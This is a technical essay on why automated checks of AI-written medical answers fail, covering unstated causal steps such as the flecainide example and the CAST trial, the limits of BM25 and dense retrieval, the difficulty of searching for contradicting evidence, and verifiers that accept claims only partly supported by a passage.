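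Measurements such as blood sugar or bone density are useful because they change faster than patients' health does, and researchers can study them in small groups. The danger is that an answer may assume, without saying so, that improving the measurement will improve the outcome, as in "This tablet lowers your blood sugar, so it will protect your heart." The tablet may protect the heart, but only a trial that counts heart attacks can show that it does.

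An answer can also apply a result to a patient it doesn't fit. Jullien and colleagues describe a 68-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and severe kidney disease who takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. A model might predict better blood sugar control and long-term kidney protection, as it would for a typical patient with diabetes. At her level of kidney function, this dose is unsafe because it greatly raises the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Here the error is in the model's answer, whereas a splitter that drops a condition introduces the same error afterwards.

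Readers of CAST could make this mistake in the other direction. The *Preliminary report* advises against the two drugs for patients with few or no symptoms after a heart attack, and says nobody knew whether the results applied to other patients. An answer that cites the trial to warn everyone with a rhythm disorder against flecainide would go beyond the evidence.

The order of events can also mislead people. Dry cough is a known side effect of enalapril, a drug for high blood pressure, so it is reasonable to suspect the drug when a patient starts coughing after starting the tablets. But the patient may also have caught a cold that week. HLTH (2026), a health-technology community, describes a test in which the cough began before the first dose, which ruled out the drug as the cause. Models still blamed enalapril, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so even after noting the correct order of events. *Clinical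 AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures* also reports that some models recommended stopping the drug, which could leave the patient's blood pressure untreated. This single made-up case can't show how often such errors happen, but it shows how an answer can draw a wrong conclusion from true facts, namely that the patient coughs, that she takes enalapril and that enalapril can cause a cough.

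Sometimes the assumption comes from the person asking. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (Wong, Ali and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search for how reiki helps insomnia. Reiki is a form of energy healing, and a reply that explains how it relaxes people assumes that it works. Doctors can ask such questions too. If the doctor in the flecainide example had asked which drug best suppresses extra heartbeats after a heart attack, a model could have ranked the drugs correctly without mentioning that suppressing the beats is a bad idea. A verifier that receives only the claims in the answer cannot detect an assumption that appears only in the question.

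### How often models get causal steps wrong

In a large evaluation of eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, physicians attributed 64–72% of the residual hallucinations (presumably those that remained after the models had reasoned step by step) to failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than gaps in medical knowledge.

The project's published annotations illustrate how such labels are made. Five models from 2024, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had to put events in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses for each of 20 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent training then marked each hallucination in the answers, gave it a type and rated its risk to the patient.

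The annotators often disagreed. On a scale where 1 means that two annotators chose identical labels, their average overlap was 0.27 for the type of hallucination and 0.35 for the risk. In one GPT-4o answer, one annotator objected to the omission of a stomach operation, another to the handling of two earlier doctor's visits, and a third to findings placed at the wrong point in the timeline. Because the labels varied this much, the narrow range of 64–72% is less precise than it looks. The range also combines wrong dates with wrong causes, and a task that asks for events in order is bound to produce errors about time. The audit is decent evidence that faulty reasoning outweighs missing knowledge in these models, but it doesn't measure how many answers relied on an unstated causal step.

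*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) cites the same range. The researchers found 178 failures in 148 of the NHS patients whose medication a language-model system had reviewed. Only 25 of the failures (14%) were factual, such as invented statements or misapplied guidelines. In 49 others, the system had failed to adapt a standard protocol to the patient, which is the same kind of mistake as the metformin one. But the remaining 104 include 30 misunderstandings of how health care is delivered in practice, and a causal check wouldn't help with those.

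Ahmed and colleagues tested causal claims directly. They took 17 hypotheses, such as "chronic peripheral venous insufficiency causes chronic non-pressure foot ulcers", from earlier research on why people with diabetes return to emergency departments. Four clinicians had judged 11 of the hypotheses supported and 6 unsupported. The researchers asked eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, whether the scientific literature supported each hypothesis and, if so, which three papers were the best evidence.

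Most of the models accepted all 11 supported hypotheses, but they were poor at rejecting the six unsupported ones. Their specificity, the share of unsupported hypotheses they correctly rejected, was between 0.17 and 0.50, so even the best rejected only three. Five of the eight models reached the right verdict on 12 of the 17 hypotheses, one more than a program that always answered "yes" would have.

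The models did worse when citing papers. Gemini Pro did best, but only 28 of the 48 papers it cited existed, and 21 of those supported the hypothesis. None of the 46 papers that Mistral's model cited existed. For each model, at most three of the real papers reported only an association, not a causal effect, so inventing evidence was a much bigger problem here than misreading it.

Six unsupported hypotheses is a very small sample, and Ahmed and colleagues call the study preliminary. Their prompt may also have pushed the models towards "yes", because it told each model to imagine that it was a researcher "trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis". Many real questions also lean towards one answer, though, and a checker that asks a model to find support for a claim may introduce the same bias.

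Jullien and colleagues tried to separate what models know from how well they apply it. They gave six models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to OpenAI's o3, short descriptions in the style of clinical trial reports, each followed by a statement. In the items on causation, the description might report how many patients improved after taking a drug, with no comparison group, and the statement might be "The treatment was effective." The other items covered unsuitable combinations of drug, dose and patient, claims that rested on someone's authority, and unstated risks. The models averaged 25% accuracy across the four types, but 91.8% when asked directly about the principle behind each item, such as whether improvement without a comparison group proves that a drug works.

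This may be strong evidence that models fail to apply a rule they have learned, but the answer key for the causal items is questionable. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the drug worked, so the right label under the benchmark's own definitions should be "neutral". The key has "contradiction", so a model that chose "neutral" for that reason would have been marked wrong. There were also only ten items of each type, all built from templates.

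All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so current models may well make fewer such errors.

### Accurate sentences that leave a wrong impression

Wong and colleagues studied what people find when they search for health information. They sent 178 queries to Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, two search tools that write answers from web pages, and had GPT-4o check the answers for certain kinds of misleading behaviour. The researchers spot-checked GPT-4o's labels and settled the doubtful cases themselves.

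Some of the queries concerned 13 diagnoses that are controversial in most of the medical literature. When the query was just the name of the condition, every answer from Google and Perplexity mentioned the controversy. When the query asked for the condition's symptoms, which assumes that the condition exists, only 56% of Google's answers and 69% of Perplexity's mentioned it. The tools could evidently find this information, since they gave it when the query was worded differently. An answer that omitted the controversy could list symptoms that all matched its sources and still leave a patient believing in a diagnosis that most doctors doubt.

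Answers about the complications of 28 medical procedures had a similar gap. Only 4% of Google's answers and 5% of Perplexity's gave figures on how rare the complications were, and 6% and 10%, respectively, mentioned benefits of the procedure. A patient who reads such a list before a breast biopsy learns what can go wrong but not how often it happens.

The wording of a question also changed the evidence. Asking why a procedure is safe led to largely different web pages than asking why the same procedure is dangerous. The average overlap was 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity, where 1 means identical sets of pages. Even when both answers cited the same page, they drew on different parts of it.

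One of the individual cases comes close to the flecainide answer. Asked whether to have a double mastectomy for cancer, Google's tool answered that many patients choose it for personal reasons, such as wanting to keep the cancer from returning. That is accurate, and a checker that compared the sentence with the cited page would find it fully supported. But according to the same page, removing both breasts has no preventive benefit over less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with certain genetic mutations. The answer left this out, so a reader will probably take the patients' hope for a medical fact.

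### Whether the reader is to blame

It is debatable whether any of this counts as an error in the answer. The tool reported what patients hope for, and if someone concludes that the operation works, that is the reader's own inference. Wong and colleagues measured what the answers contained and didn't test readers, so their results show that important context was missing but not how many people drew the wrong conclusion. A checker that flagged every possible misreading would also be impractical, because almost any true statement can mislead somebody.

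Wong and colleagues respond with an idea from linguistics, that people assume a reply is relevant to what they need. Someone who asks about an operation usually wants to decide whether to have it. A clinician who knew that it offered no extra protection would say so, so the patient takes silence to mean that it does. This seems right for patients, who can't easily supply the missing information themselves, but it is less clear for a cardiologist who asks a narrow question and wants a narrow reply.

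The objection fails for the flecainide answer in any case. One way to test whether a text implies a claim is to add a denial of that claim and see whether the result still makes sense. "Flecainide suppresses these beats, but it doesn't lower the risk of death" is consistent, so the statement about suppression doesn't imply a benefit on its own. With the same denial added, the advice becomes "Flecainide suppresses these beats, so it is a sensible choice for this patient, who has no symptoms, although it doesn't lower the risk of death." This doesn't make sense, because the denial leaves no reason to choose the drug. The model's answer therefore depends on the claim that suppression prevents deaths, regardless of who reads it.

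This suggests that when an answer recommends something, or joins facts with "so" or "because", a checker should evaluate the assumptions that step requires as part of the answer. The case for doing so is weaker when the answer only places two facts next to each other, and depends largely on who is asking and what they are about to do.

### Why a plausible mechanism is weak evidence

A reader who knew more physiology might still have accepted the flecainide answer, because the idea behind it was reasonable enough that cardiologists needed a large trial to find out it was wrong.

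Plausible mechanisms fail partly because the risk of failure accumulates across steps. Suppose a treatment has to work through four steps to help a patient, and each step has an 80% chance of holding. If the steps are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Each step looks safe when a claim-by-claim checker examines it alone, but the whole chain is more likely to fail than to hold.

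Even if every step in the causal chain holds, the chain leaves out the drug's other effects. In CAST, the drugs did more harm by other routes than any good they did by suppressing abnormal heartbeats, and no amount of further evidence about suppression would have revealed this.

Plausible mechanisms are also easy to find once the outcome is known. If the patients on flecainide had lived longer, textbooks would presumably explain that calming an irritable heart prevents fatal rhythms. More of them died, so the natural explanation is that the drug provokes fatal rhythms in a damaged heart. Both explanations sound convincing, and we know which one to look for only because we have the death counts.

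Experience with patients hadn't revealed this danger. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1990), an article in *The American Journal of Cardiology*, there was no sign of it in earlier drug databases covering more than 3,000 patients who had taken encainide or flecainide. The danger showed up in CAST, with only about 730 patients on the drugs, because they could be compared with a similar number on placebo. At the trial's death rates, a doctor with 20 such patients would expect between one and two of them to die within ten months if they took one of these drugs, and a little under one if they didn't. Nobody could notice that difference in a single practice, especially since some heart patients die whatever their doctors do.

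Mechanisms still help researchers decide which treatments to test. They can also justify caution where no trial exists, because a reason to hold back needs less proof than a reason to treat a patient who feels well. The warning about metformin in severe kidney disease makes sense partly because the kidneys clear the drug from the body, and a doctor needn't wait for a trial before lowering the dose.

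A checker could test the missing step in the flecainide answer if it were stated. That step is the claim that suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack prevents deaths, which CAST refutes. Some researchers try to expose such gaps by turning an answer into a graph of causes and effects. Another option is to ask a model what would have to be true for the advice to follow, but the model would have to pick the assumption that matters from among many others, such as that the patient resembles those in the trials and that the dose is safe. Ahmed and colleagues' results suggest that a model asked to verify the assumption might also simply accept it.

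## Why evidence search finds similar wording instead of relevant proof

CAST refutes the flecainide advice, but a verifier can use the trial only if the retriever returns a report of it. MedScore gives its verifier five passages per claim, so a trial report ranked sixth never reaches the verifier. Retrievers pick passages by similarity to the claim, and a passage can be very similar to a claim without proving or disproving it.

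### How a retriever scores a passage

Sparse retrieval ranks passages by the words they share with the query. The standard method, BM25, adds up a score for every query word t that appears in a passage d:

BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) ÷ (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| ÷ L))

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5))

f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, |d| is the passage's length, and L is the average passage length in the collection. N is the number of passages in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. IDF (inverse document frequency) is the word's weight, which is higher for rare words. k₁ controls how quickly repeats of a word stop raising the score, and b controls how much the formula lowers the scores of long passages. Common values are k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4.

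Suppose the query is "Flecainide is a sensible choice after a heart attack" and the collection holds a million passages, including these two constructed ones:

- **Passage A:** "Flecainide suppresses extra beats in most patients after a heart attack."
- **Passage B:** "In survivors of myocardial infarction, more patients died on flecainide than on placebo."

Search software usually drops very common words such as "is" and "after", and neither passage contains "sensible" or "choice". If both passages are average in length, a word that occurs once adds exactly its weight to the passage's score.

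| Query word | Passages containing it | Weight | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flecainide | 1,000 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| heart | 50,000 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| attack | 10,000 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Total | | | 14.5 | 6.9 |

Passage A scores twice as high because passage B uses the medical term for a heart attack. Mentioning flecainide more often wouldn't raise passage B's score enough to catch up. Repeats can raise a word's contribution to at most k₁ + 1 = 1.9 times its weight, which would give passage B a score of 13.1.

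Dense retrieval avoids this dependence on exact words. A model turns the query and each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, and its training gives texts on related subjects similar vectors. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" should therefore end up close together. The retriever ranks passages by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the query's, usually with cosine similarity:

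cos(q, p) = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers with no clear meaning, but a simplified example could use three that stand for rhythm drugs, heart attacks and deaths. If the claim is (3, 2, 0), passage A is (3, 1, 0) and passage B is (2, 2, 3), then passage A scores 11 ÷ 11.4 = 0.96 and passage B scores 10 ÷ 14.9 = 0.67.

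The trial ranks lower again, this time because the claim doesn't mention deaths. The part of passage B that matters most to the patient therefore makes the passage less similar to the claim.

### Same topic, same relation, actual support

A passage can match a claim that a drug is good for patients with a particular disease in three ways. It can cover the same topic by mentioning the drug and the disease. It can address the same relation between them, which is whether the drug is good for those patients. Or it can settle the claim by entailing or contradicting it.

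| Passage | Same topic | Same relation | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kidneys clear part of each dose of flecainide. | Partly | No | None |
| Flecainide suppresses extra beats after a heart attack. | Yes | No | None |
| An old handbook recommends flecainide after a heart attack. | Yes | Yes | Supports it |
| More patients died on flecainide than on placebo after a heart attack. | Yes | Yes | Refutes it |

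BM25 and cosine similarity mostly measure how closely a passage's wording matches the question's. A close match may also provide relevant evidence, because a passage that answers a question tends to repeat its words. But neither formula tests whether a passage is about the drug's effect on heartbeats or on survival, or whether the handbook is weaker evidence than the trial.

The search fails partly because "sensible choice" names no outcome, so even a perfect measure of similarity has nothing in the claim to match with evidence about deaths. The answer left out the step "suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack prevents deaths", and a search for that would be much more likely to find CAST.

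### What raises a dense retriever's score

Several features unrelated to proof raise a passage's score. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) measured their effects using pairs of documents built from Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked the facts. Each test used 250 questions, and each pair was designed to differ in one feature.

Exact spelling made a large difference to the scores. For the question "When was Seyhun born?", a document that gave the date scored higher when it used the name "Seyhun" than when it used "Houshang Seyhoun". Length mattered too, since a sentence containing the answer scored higher alone than when the rest of its article followed. Scores fell when the researchers moved that sentence from the start of a document to a later position, and rose when other sentences repeated the name in the question.

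These biases could work against abstracts of medical trials, which usually start with the background and methods and give the result near the end. Abstracts also use formal drug and disease names, whereas a patient's question or a chatbot's answer may not. A one-line statement that flecainide suppresses extra beats has an advantage because it is short, makes its claim immediately, and probably uses wording closer to the question or answer.

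Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the biases in pairs of documents. One document repeated the name from the question and said something about it without giving the answer. The other contained the answer between two copies of the same four unrelated sentences. The eight retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The best score came from ReasonIR-8B, a model trained for searches that need reasoning.

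This test was deliberately unfair. In one example, the sentence naming a video game's publisher sits among sentences about a Nigerian town, whereas a real abstract stays on its subject. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often a medical search fails, but they show that containing the answer adds little to a passage's score compared with these other features.

The choice of document also affected the final answers. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when given the document that contained the correct fact. When the researchers inserted a false answer into the biased document, the retrievers ranked that document above the evidence every time, and models that read it did worse than models given no document.

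### Searching for the answer the model expects

Dense retrievers are built on language models, which learn many facts in training. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tests whether this makes a retriever favor passages containing the answer its model would predict over other passages that address the question.

They used general-knowledge facts, such as who George Washington's siblings were. For each question, they measured how much more probable the retriever's underlying model found the well-known answer than an alternative:

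x = log p(well-known answer) − log p(alternative answer)

They then wrote two template sentences that differed only in the answer and compared their retrieval scores. If the scores depended only on whether a passage covered the right person and relation, x would make no difference. In all eight retrievers, the passage with the well-known answer tended to have a bigger scoring advantage when x was larger. Over 1,000 examples per retriever, the correlation ranged from 0.21 for DPR, an early dense retriever, to 0.52 for Qwen3-Embedding-4B.

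A harder test compared two sentences. One stated the right relation with the alternative answer, while the other contained the well-known answer but stated a different relation. The correlations were weaker, from 0.13 to 0.30, but still positive for every retriever. So the more strongly a model predicted an answer, the better a sentence containing it tended to score against the other, even though that sentence didn't address the question.

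These effects are modest. Correlations of 0.52 and 0.13 account for about 27% and less than 2% of the variation in the score differences, respectively. The researchers also included only cases where the model predicted the well-known answer, and short template sentences leave out most of what distinguishes real passages. But the pattern held within most individual relations and on a separate set of questions where all the compared answers were correct.

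Nobody has shown the same bias in medical text, though Avigad and colleagues say that when a condition has several treatments, a retriever might favour passages on the most popular one. They also warn that it could return outdated answers, which would matter in medicine, where a trial can discredit a treatment that older texts recommend. A checker has a further problem because the claim it searches with already contains an answer. When the query includes "flecainide", passages about flecainide have an advantage whatever the retriever's bias, and a passage recommending a safer drug may never appear.

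### Exact words or general meaning

Dense retrieval might seem the obvious choice for medicine, with its many synonyms and abbreviations. Test results are more mixed. They usually use a measure called nDCG@10, which scores the first ten passages and gives more credit for relevant ones near the top:

nDCG@10 = (sum over ranks 1 to 10 of relevance ÷ log₂(rank + 1)) ÷ (the same sum for a perfect ranking)

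Researchers often multiply the result by 100. If a collection contains only one relevant passage, a retriever scores 100 for ranking it first, 50 for third, 29 for tenth and 0 for anything lower.

*When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tested retrievers on clinical questions that guidelines don't cover. BM25 scored 67.3, and of the thirteen dense retrievers, only BGE-large, a general-purpose model, clearly beat it, with 75.9. MedCPT, which was trained on PubMed searches, scored 34.8. BM25 found 72.6% of the relevant passages within its first five results, and BGE-large found 82.9%. Even with these two retrievers, a checker that reads only five passages would therefore miss about 17% to 27% of the evidence on such questions.

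Tests on hospital records help explain why neither approach is always better. In *CliniQ*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) split 1,000 discharge summaries into short passages and searched them for 1,246 diseases, procedures and drugs. They used GPT-4o to help label how each relevant passage matched its search term. Dense retrievers' advantage came mostly from passages that worded the term differently, such as "RA" for rheumatoid arthritis. They struggled with drug names, where most queries were a single word and the relevant passages usually contained it. Implied matches were the hardest for all methods, as when a record mentions amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, but not high blood pressure.

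Many systems run both sparse and dense searches and merge the rankings. Reciprocal rank fusion scores each passage by adding 1 ÷ (60 + rank) from each list. A passage ranked tenth on both lists scores 0.029, higher than the 0.025 for a passage ranked first on one list and fiftieth on the other. *Healthier LLMs* (2026) found that merging sparse and dense rankings improved results for every embedding model tested on questions about public-health guidance. The best model, NV-Embed-v2, already found 98% of the relevant passages in its first ten results without sparse retrieval, so finding the text that answers a question is now fairly easy when the two resemble each other.

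"Surface-level" search can therefore fail in two opposite ways. BM25 can miss a relevant passage that uses different words from the query, while a dense retriever can fail to account for a small word that changes a passage's meaning. For example, "flecainide reduced deaths" and "flecainide did not reduce deaths" are likely to have very similar vectors because they are about the same things, although one supports the advice and the other refutes it. Matching by general meaning instead of exact words reduces the first fault but can make the second worse.

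### Finding studies that disagree

A retriever only has to return both of those two sentences, not determine which is right. But passages that agree with the claim can fill all the available places in the results, and a checker given only those passages will approve the claim.

Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Negation is Not Semantic*, compared five ways of finding supporting and contradicting evidence. They used SciFact, a collection of 5,183 abstracts with scientific claims that annotators had labelled as supported or contradicted. Their sample had 124 supported and 64 contradicted claims. Each system had to find passages and classify them, with a small language model as the verifier. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average number of points per claim. A claim gets 1 point if its first correct passage ranks first, ½ if it ranks second, ⅓ if third and so on.

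| System | Supporting evidence | Contradicting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| BM25 merged with dense retrieval | 0.859 | 0.385 |
| Dense retrieval with 25 negated queries per claim | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Dense retrieval with a negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| BM25 with a negation filter | 0.810 | 0.750 |

The "adversarial" system in the third row searched for the claim combined with phrases such as "no effect of" and "fails to show". Its score of 0.023 is equivalent to ranking a contradicting abstract first for one or two of the 64 claims and finding nothing for the rest. The much simpler filter passes the verifier only sentences that contain one of 23 negation phrases, such as "no evidence of".

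Sahoo and colleagues take this as evidence that dense retrieval blurs negation and BM25 does not, but their results don't support the claim about BM25. Without the filter, BM25 scored only 0.109, perhaps because "no" and "not" are so common that its formula gives them almost no weight. With the filter, dense retrieval beat BM25 by about one claim. Exact word matching did outperform similarity of meaning here, but in the filter, after the search. The researchers chose BM25 for their final system because its combined score was slightly higher (0.790 against 0.779) and a dense index of 30 million abstracts would have been too expensive.

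The adversarial system's ranking formula also contributed to its failure. In one example, the claim was that the protein ALDH1 is associated with better outcomes in breast cancer, but an abstract linked it to a poor prognosis. The verifier gave a 99% probability of contradiction when it compared the abstract with the claim, but 0% when the order was reversed. The system averaged the two, which lowered the score for a clear refutation to about 50%.

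This example also shows the limits of a negation filter. "Correlated with poor prognosis" refutes the claim without a "no" or "not". The main result of CAST, that more patients died on the drugs than on placebo, also uses neither word, so a filter that keeps only negated sentences would discard the sentence that refutes the flecainide advice.

### The same task with 30 million abstracts

Finding contradictions is much harder in a realistic collection of articles. In 2025, TREC, a series of retrieval competitions run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, included a biomedical task called BioGen. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues) names hallucinations as a key challenge for language models that answer biomedical questions. One part of the competition gave teams a sentence from an answer and asked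 for up to three PubMed articles that supported it and three that contradicted it.

Llama-3-70B judged the 23 submissions. The best one found 19.4% of the contradicting articles, and 14.1% of the articles it offered as contradictions were judged correct. Sahoo and colleagues' filtered BM25 system found 57.4% of the supporting articles but 14.0% of the contradicting ones, and 6.6% of its suggested contradictions were correct. When human assessors examined eight submissions under strict rules, three had no correct contradictions and the best found 10% of the contradicting articles.

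Some of this gap may exist because few articles contradict any given sentence. The verifier also makes mistakes after the search. But the best systems in this competition were far better at confirming an answer than at challenging it, and a medical checker needs to do both.

In *SIB Text-Mining group at TREC BioGen 2025*, Mottin, Mottaz and colleagues found that searching separately for each claim and its opposite was worse at finding contradictions than a simpler system they had built. For the separate searches, a model split each sentence into smaller claims and wrote the opposite of each, so "Sleep apnea can be prevented by losing weight" also produced a search for "cannot be prevented". The team combined dense retrieval with BM25 and asked another model which abstracts confirmed each version. The two systems that worked this way scored 2.15 and 2.23 on contradictions, on a scale from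 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. The simpler system, which ran one keyword search and then tested for entailment, scored 4.21.

The systems also used different models, so the comparison doesn't prove that the negated searches made the results worse. But they might not help, because a negated claim has nearly the same words and vector as the original, so both searches will find much the same passages. "Flecainide is not a sensible choice after a heart attack" is no closer to a table of deaths than the original claim was. A more useful opposite would name a concrete harm, as in "Flecainide increases deaths after a heart attack", but writing it requires some idea of what could go wrong.

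### When the search itself needs clinical reasoning

Sometimes the link between a query and its evidence is a medical conclusion that the query doesn't state. For example, a doctor might describe a patient with fever, a new heart murmur and spots on the fingers. The most useful passage could explain how to treat endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining, and mention none of those signs.

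*R2MED* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 876 such queries drawn from online questions, exam questions and patient cases. A passage counts as relevant if it supports the answer or the reasoning that leads to it. BM25 scored 15.1 on nDCG@10, and only 0.7 on exam questions about which examination a patient should have. The best of the fifteen retrievers, NV-Embed-v2, scored 31.4, about half the 63.2 it scored on a collection of general search tasks. MedCPT was trained on medical searches but scored only 9.0.

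Since then, researchers have raised the scores considerably by adding steps before or after the search:

| First search | Added step | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | None | 15.1 |
| BM25 | o3-mini writes an answer first | 41.0 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | None | 31.4 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | o3-mini writes an answer first | 41.4 |
| E5-Mistral | None | 24.7 |
| E5-Mistral | Jev reorders the first 100 passages | 44.8 |
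| Reason-Embed | None | 42.0 |
| Reason-Embed | A 14-billion-parameter model rewrites the query | 49.3 |
| DIVER-Retriever-4B | GroupRank-32B reorders the passages | 52.3 |

A model can write a tentative answer before the search, so that the retriever looks for passages that resemble it. On the R2MED leaderboard, when OpenAI's o3-mini answered first, BM25 almost caught up with NV-Embed-v2, and its score on diagnosis questions rose from 2.6 to 55.2. Once the query contains the name of the disease, matching words is enough. But on a set of Chinese patient cases, where the task was to find similar patients, the same step lowered BM25's score from 12.0 to 7.9.

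In the flecainide example, a model might add "myocardial infarction" to the query. If each of those two words appears in 10,000 passages, the score of passage B (the trial) rises from 6.9 to 16.1, overtaking passage A, which stays at 14.5.

But this method only works well if the tentative answer is right. Zhang and colleagues compared six models and found that those with more accurate answers also retrieved better passages. A model might write that flecainide protects patients by suppressing extra heartbeats, and the search would then return more passages about suppression. This is search-by-answer bias again, but here it is by design. The method is a sensible way to find evidence for a diagnosis, but it is risky for testing whether an answer is wrong.

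Other systems rewrite the query to suit the collection. *SkillQR* (Jiang, Long and colleagues, 2026) had one model inspect samples of the documents and write instructions for the kinds of text it found. A second model then picked the best instruction for each query and read the first five search results before rewriting the query. This raised scores from 42.0 to 49.3 with one retriever and from 42.7 to 48.9 with another. A competing rewriter, trained on a mostly non-medical benchmark, gained only 0.3 and 2.2 points. But rewriting is slow. *SkillQR*'s larger model took 38 seconds per query on the mostly non-medical benchmark, so checking an answer's ten claims one after another would take more than six minutes.

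**Reordering the results.** A reranker is a second model that reads the query together with the passages the retriever found and sorts them again. It can detect that a passage is about heartbeats when the claim is about survival, which a comparison of two precomputed vectors may miss. Older rerankers were unreliable on R2MED, where all three that Zhang and colleagues tried made NV-Embed-v2's results worse. Newer ones do much better. In *DecisionRank*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reranked E5-Mistral's first 100 passages. Their own 8-billion-parameter model raised the score from 24.7 to 43.6, and the commercial model Jev raised it to 44.8.

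A reranker can't recover a passage that the first search missed. If it reorders only the top 100 passages and the CAST report is ranked 101st, the report is left out. This may be why published scores depend so much on the first search. GroupRank-32B scored 40.2 in Wu and colleagues' test with passages from E5-Mistral, but 52.3 when it reordered passages from DIVER-Retriever-4B, a retriever built for searches that need reasoning. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the second score, and the two tests may differ in other ways.

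Scores on R2MED have risen from 31 to 52 since the first tests, but even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system can find evidence against a claim, because the benchmark counts passages as relevant only if they support an answer. Language models also made many of the relevance judgments, although medical reviewers checked the results.

The wrong kind of reasoning could even make the flecainide search worse. Wei and colleagues define causal reasoning in retrieval as finding documents that identify root causes or mechanisms behind the effects in a query. This suits many questions, but for the claim about flecainide it could favour a passage on how the drug suppresses irregular heartbeats over a trial that counts deaths without explaining them. A retriever for medical claims would also need to rank the right type of study higher. Searching a database of explicit relations is another option,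 but it depends on someone having recorded the right relation.

### Why an empty search doesn't refute a claim

A search can fail to find a supporting passage for reasons other than the claim being false. The evidence may be in the collection but worded differently from the claim, or ranked just below the cut-off. It may be in the full text of an article when the system has only the abstract. The claim may also combine so many conditions that no study has covered them all, or concern something nobody has studied.

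How much an empty search tells us depends on how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. Suppose that PubMed contains a contradicting study for half of the claims in a batch. A system finds such a study 19% of the time when it exists, roughly the best recall at BioGen, and never raises a false alarm. If the system finds nothing, the probability that a contradicting study exists is

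0.5 × 0.81 ÷ (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5) = 45%.

The search has barely changed the odds. With the 98% recall that NV-Embed-v2 achieved for public-health guidance, an empty result would lower the probability from 50% to 2%. But that recall applies to questions whose answers are in the collection, so it is little evidence of how well the search would work for claims from elsewhere.

A checker should therefore keep "no evidence found" separate from "refuted". Merging them, as FActScore does, makes an answer about a rare condition look less accurate because fewer people have written about the condition. A checker that then deletes or rewrites unsupported claims could remove a correct warning for the same reason.

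## Deciding whether a claim is supported, with and without evidence

Once a search has returned a passage, the verifier compares it with the claim and labels the claim supported, refuted or undecided. Some verifiers are small models trained only to recognise entailment, while others are general language models following written instructions. Both can make mistakes even when the passage is relevant, often because the passage supports most of the claim but not the part that matters to the patient.

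### Matching words without matching claims

Suppose the verifier receives this claim from the flecainide answer:

> For a patient with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack and no symptoms, flecainide is a sensible treatment if kidney function is normal.

A verifier might answer "supported" to the claim that flecainide is a sensible choice, because the claim shares many words with the passage on how the drug suppresses extra beats. The right verdict is "undecided", because suppressing extra beats doesn't by itself make the drug a sensible choice.

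A passage supports a claim about treatment only if several details match. Each constructed passage below shares the claim's vocabulary but does not match it on one of these details.

| Detail | Passage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Flecainide is a sensible treatment for extra heartbeats in people with healthy hearts. | This patient has had a heart attack. |
| Dose | Patients took 100 mg of flecainide twice a day without problems. | It couldn't support an answer that recommended 200 mg. |
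| Strength | Doctors may consider flecainide after a heart attack if other drugs have failed. | A last resort is not the same as a sensible choice. |
| Outcome | Flecainide suppresses extra beats after a heart attack. | The passage is about heartbeats, not survival. |

A strict verifier might leave the claim undecided even with the CAST report, because the report may not mention kidney function. A doctor would see that normal kidneys don't make the trial irrelevant, but this takes medical knowledge as well as careful reading.

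### Quotations that support part of a claim

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often a quotation supports an entire claim. They gave fourteen models sections of four American guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. The models answered 222 questions that GPT-4o-mini had written from these guidelines, and had to back every claim with a word-for-word quotation. A program checked whether each quotation appeared in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting. DeepSeek V4 Flash then judged whether the quotation alone supported every point of the claim.

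The table shows seven of the models. Each percentage is a share of all the claims that model made. For the last column, the judge searched the guideline sections for evidence missing from the quotations.

| Model | Has a genuine quotation | Quotation fully supports claim | Fully supported after further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
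| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

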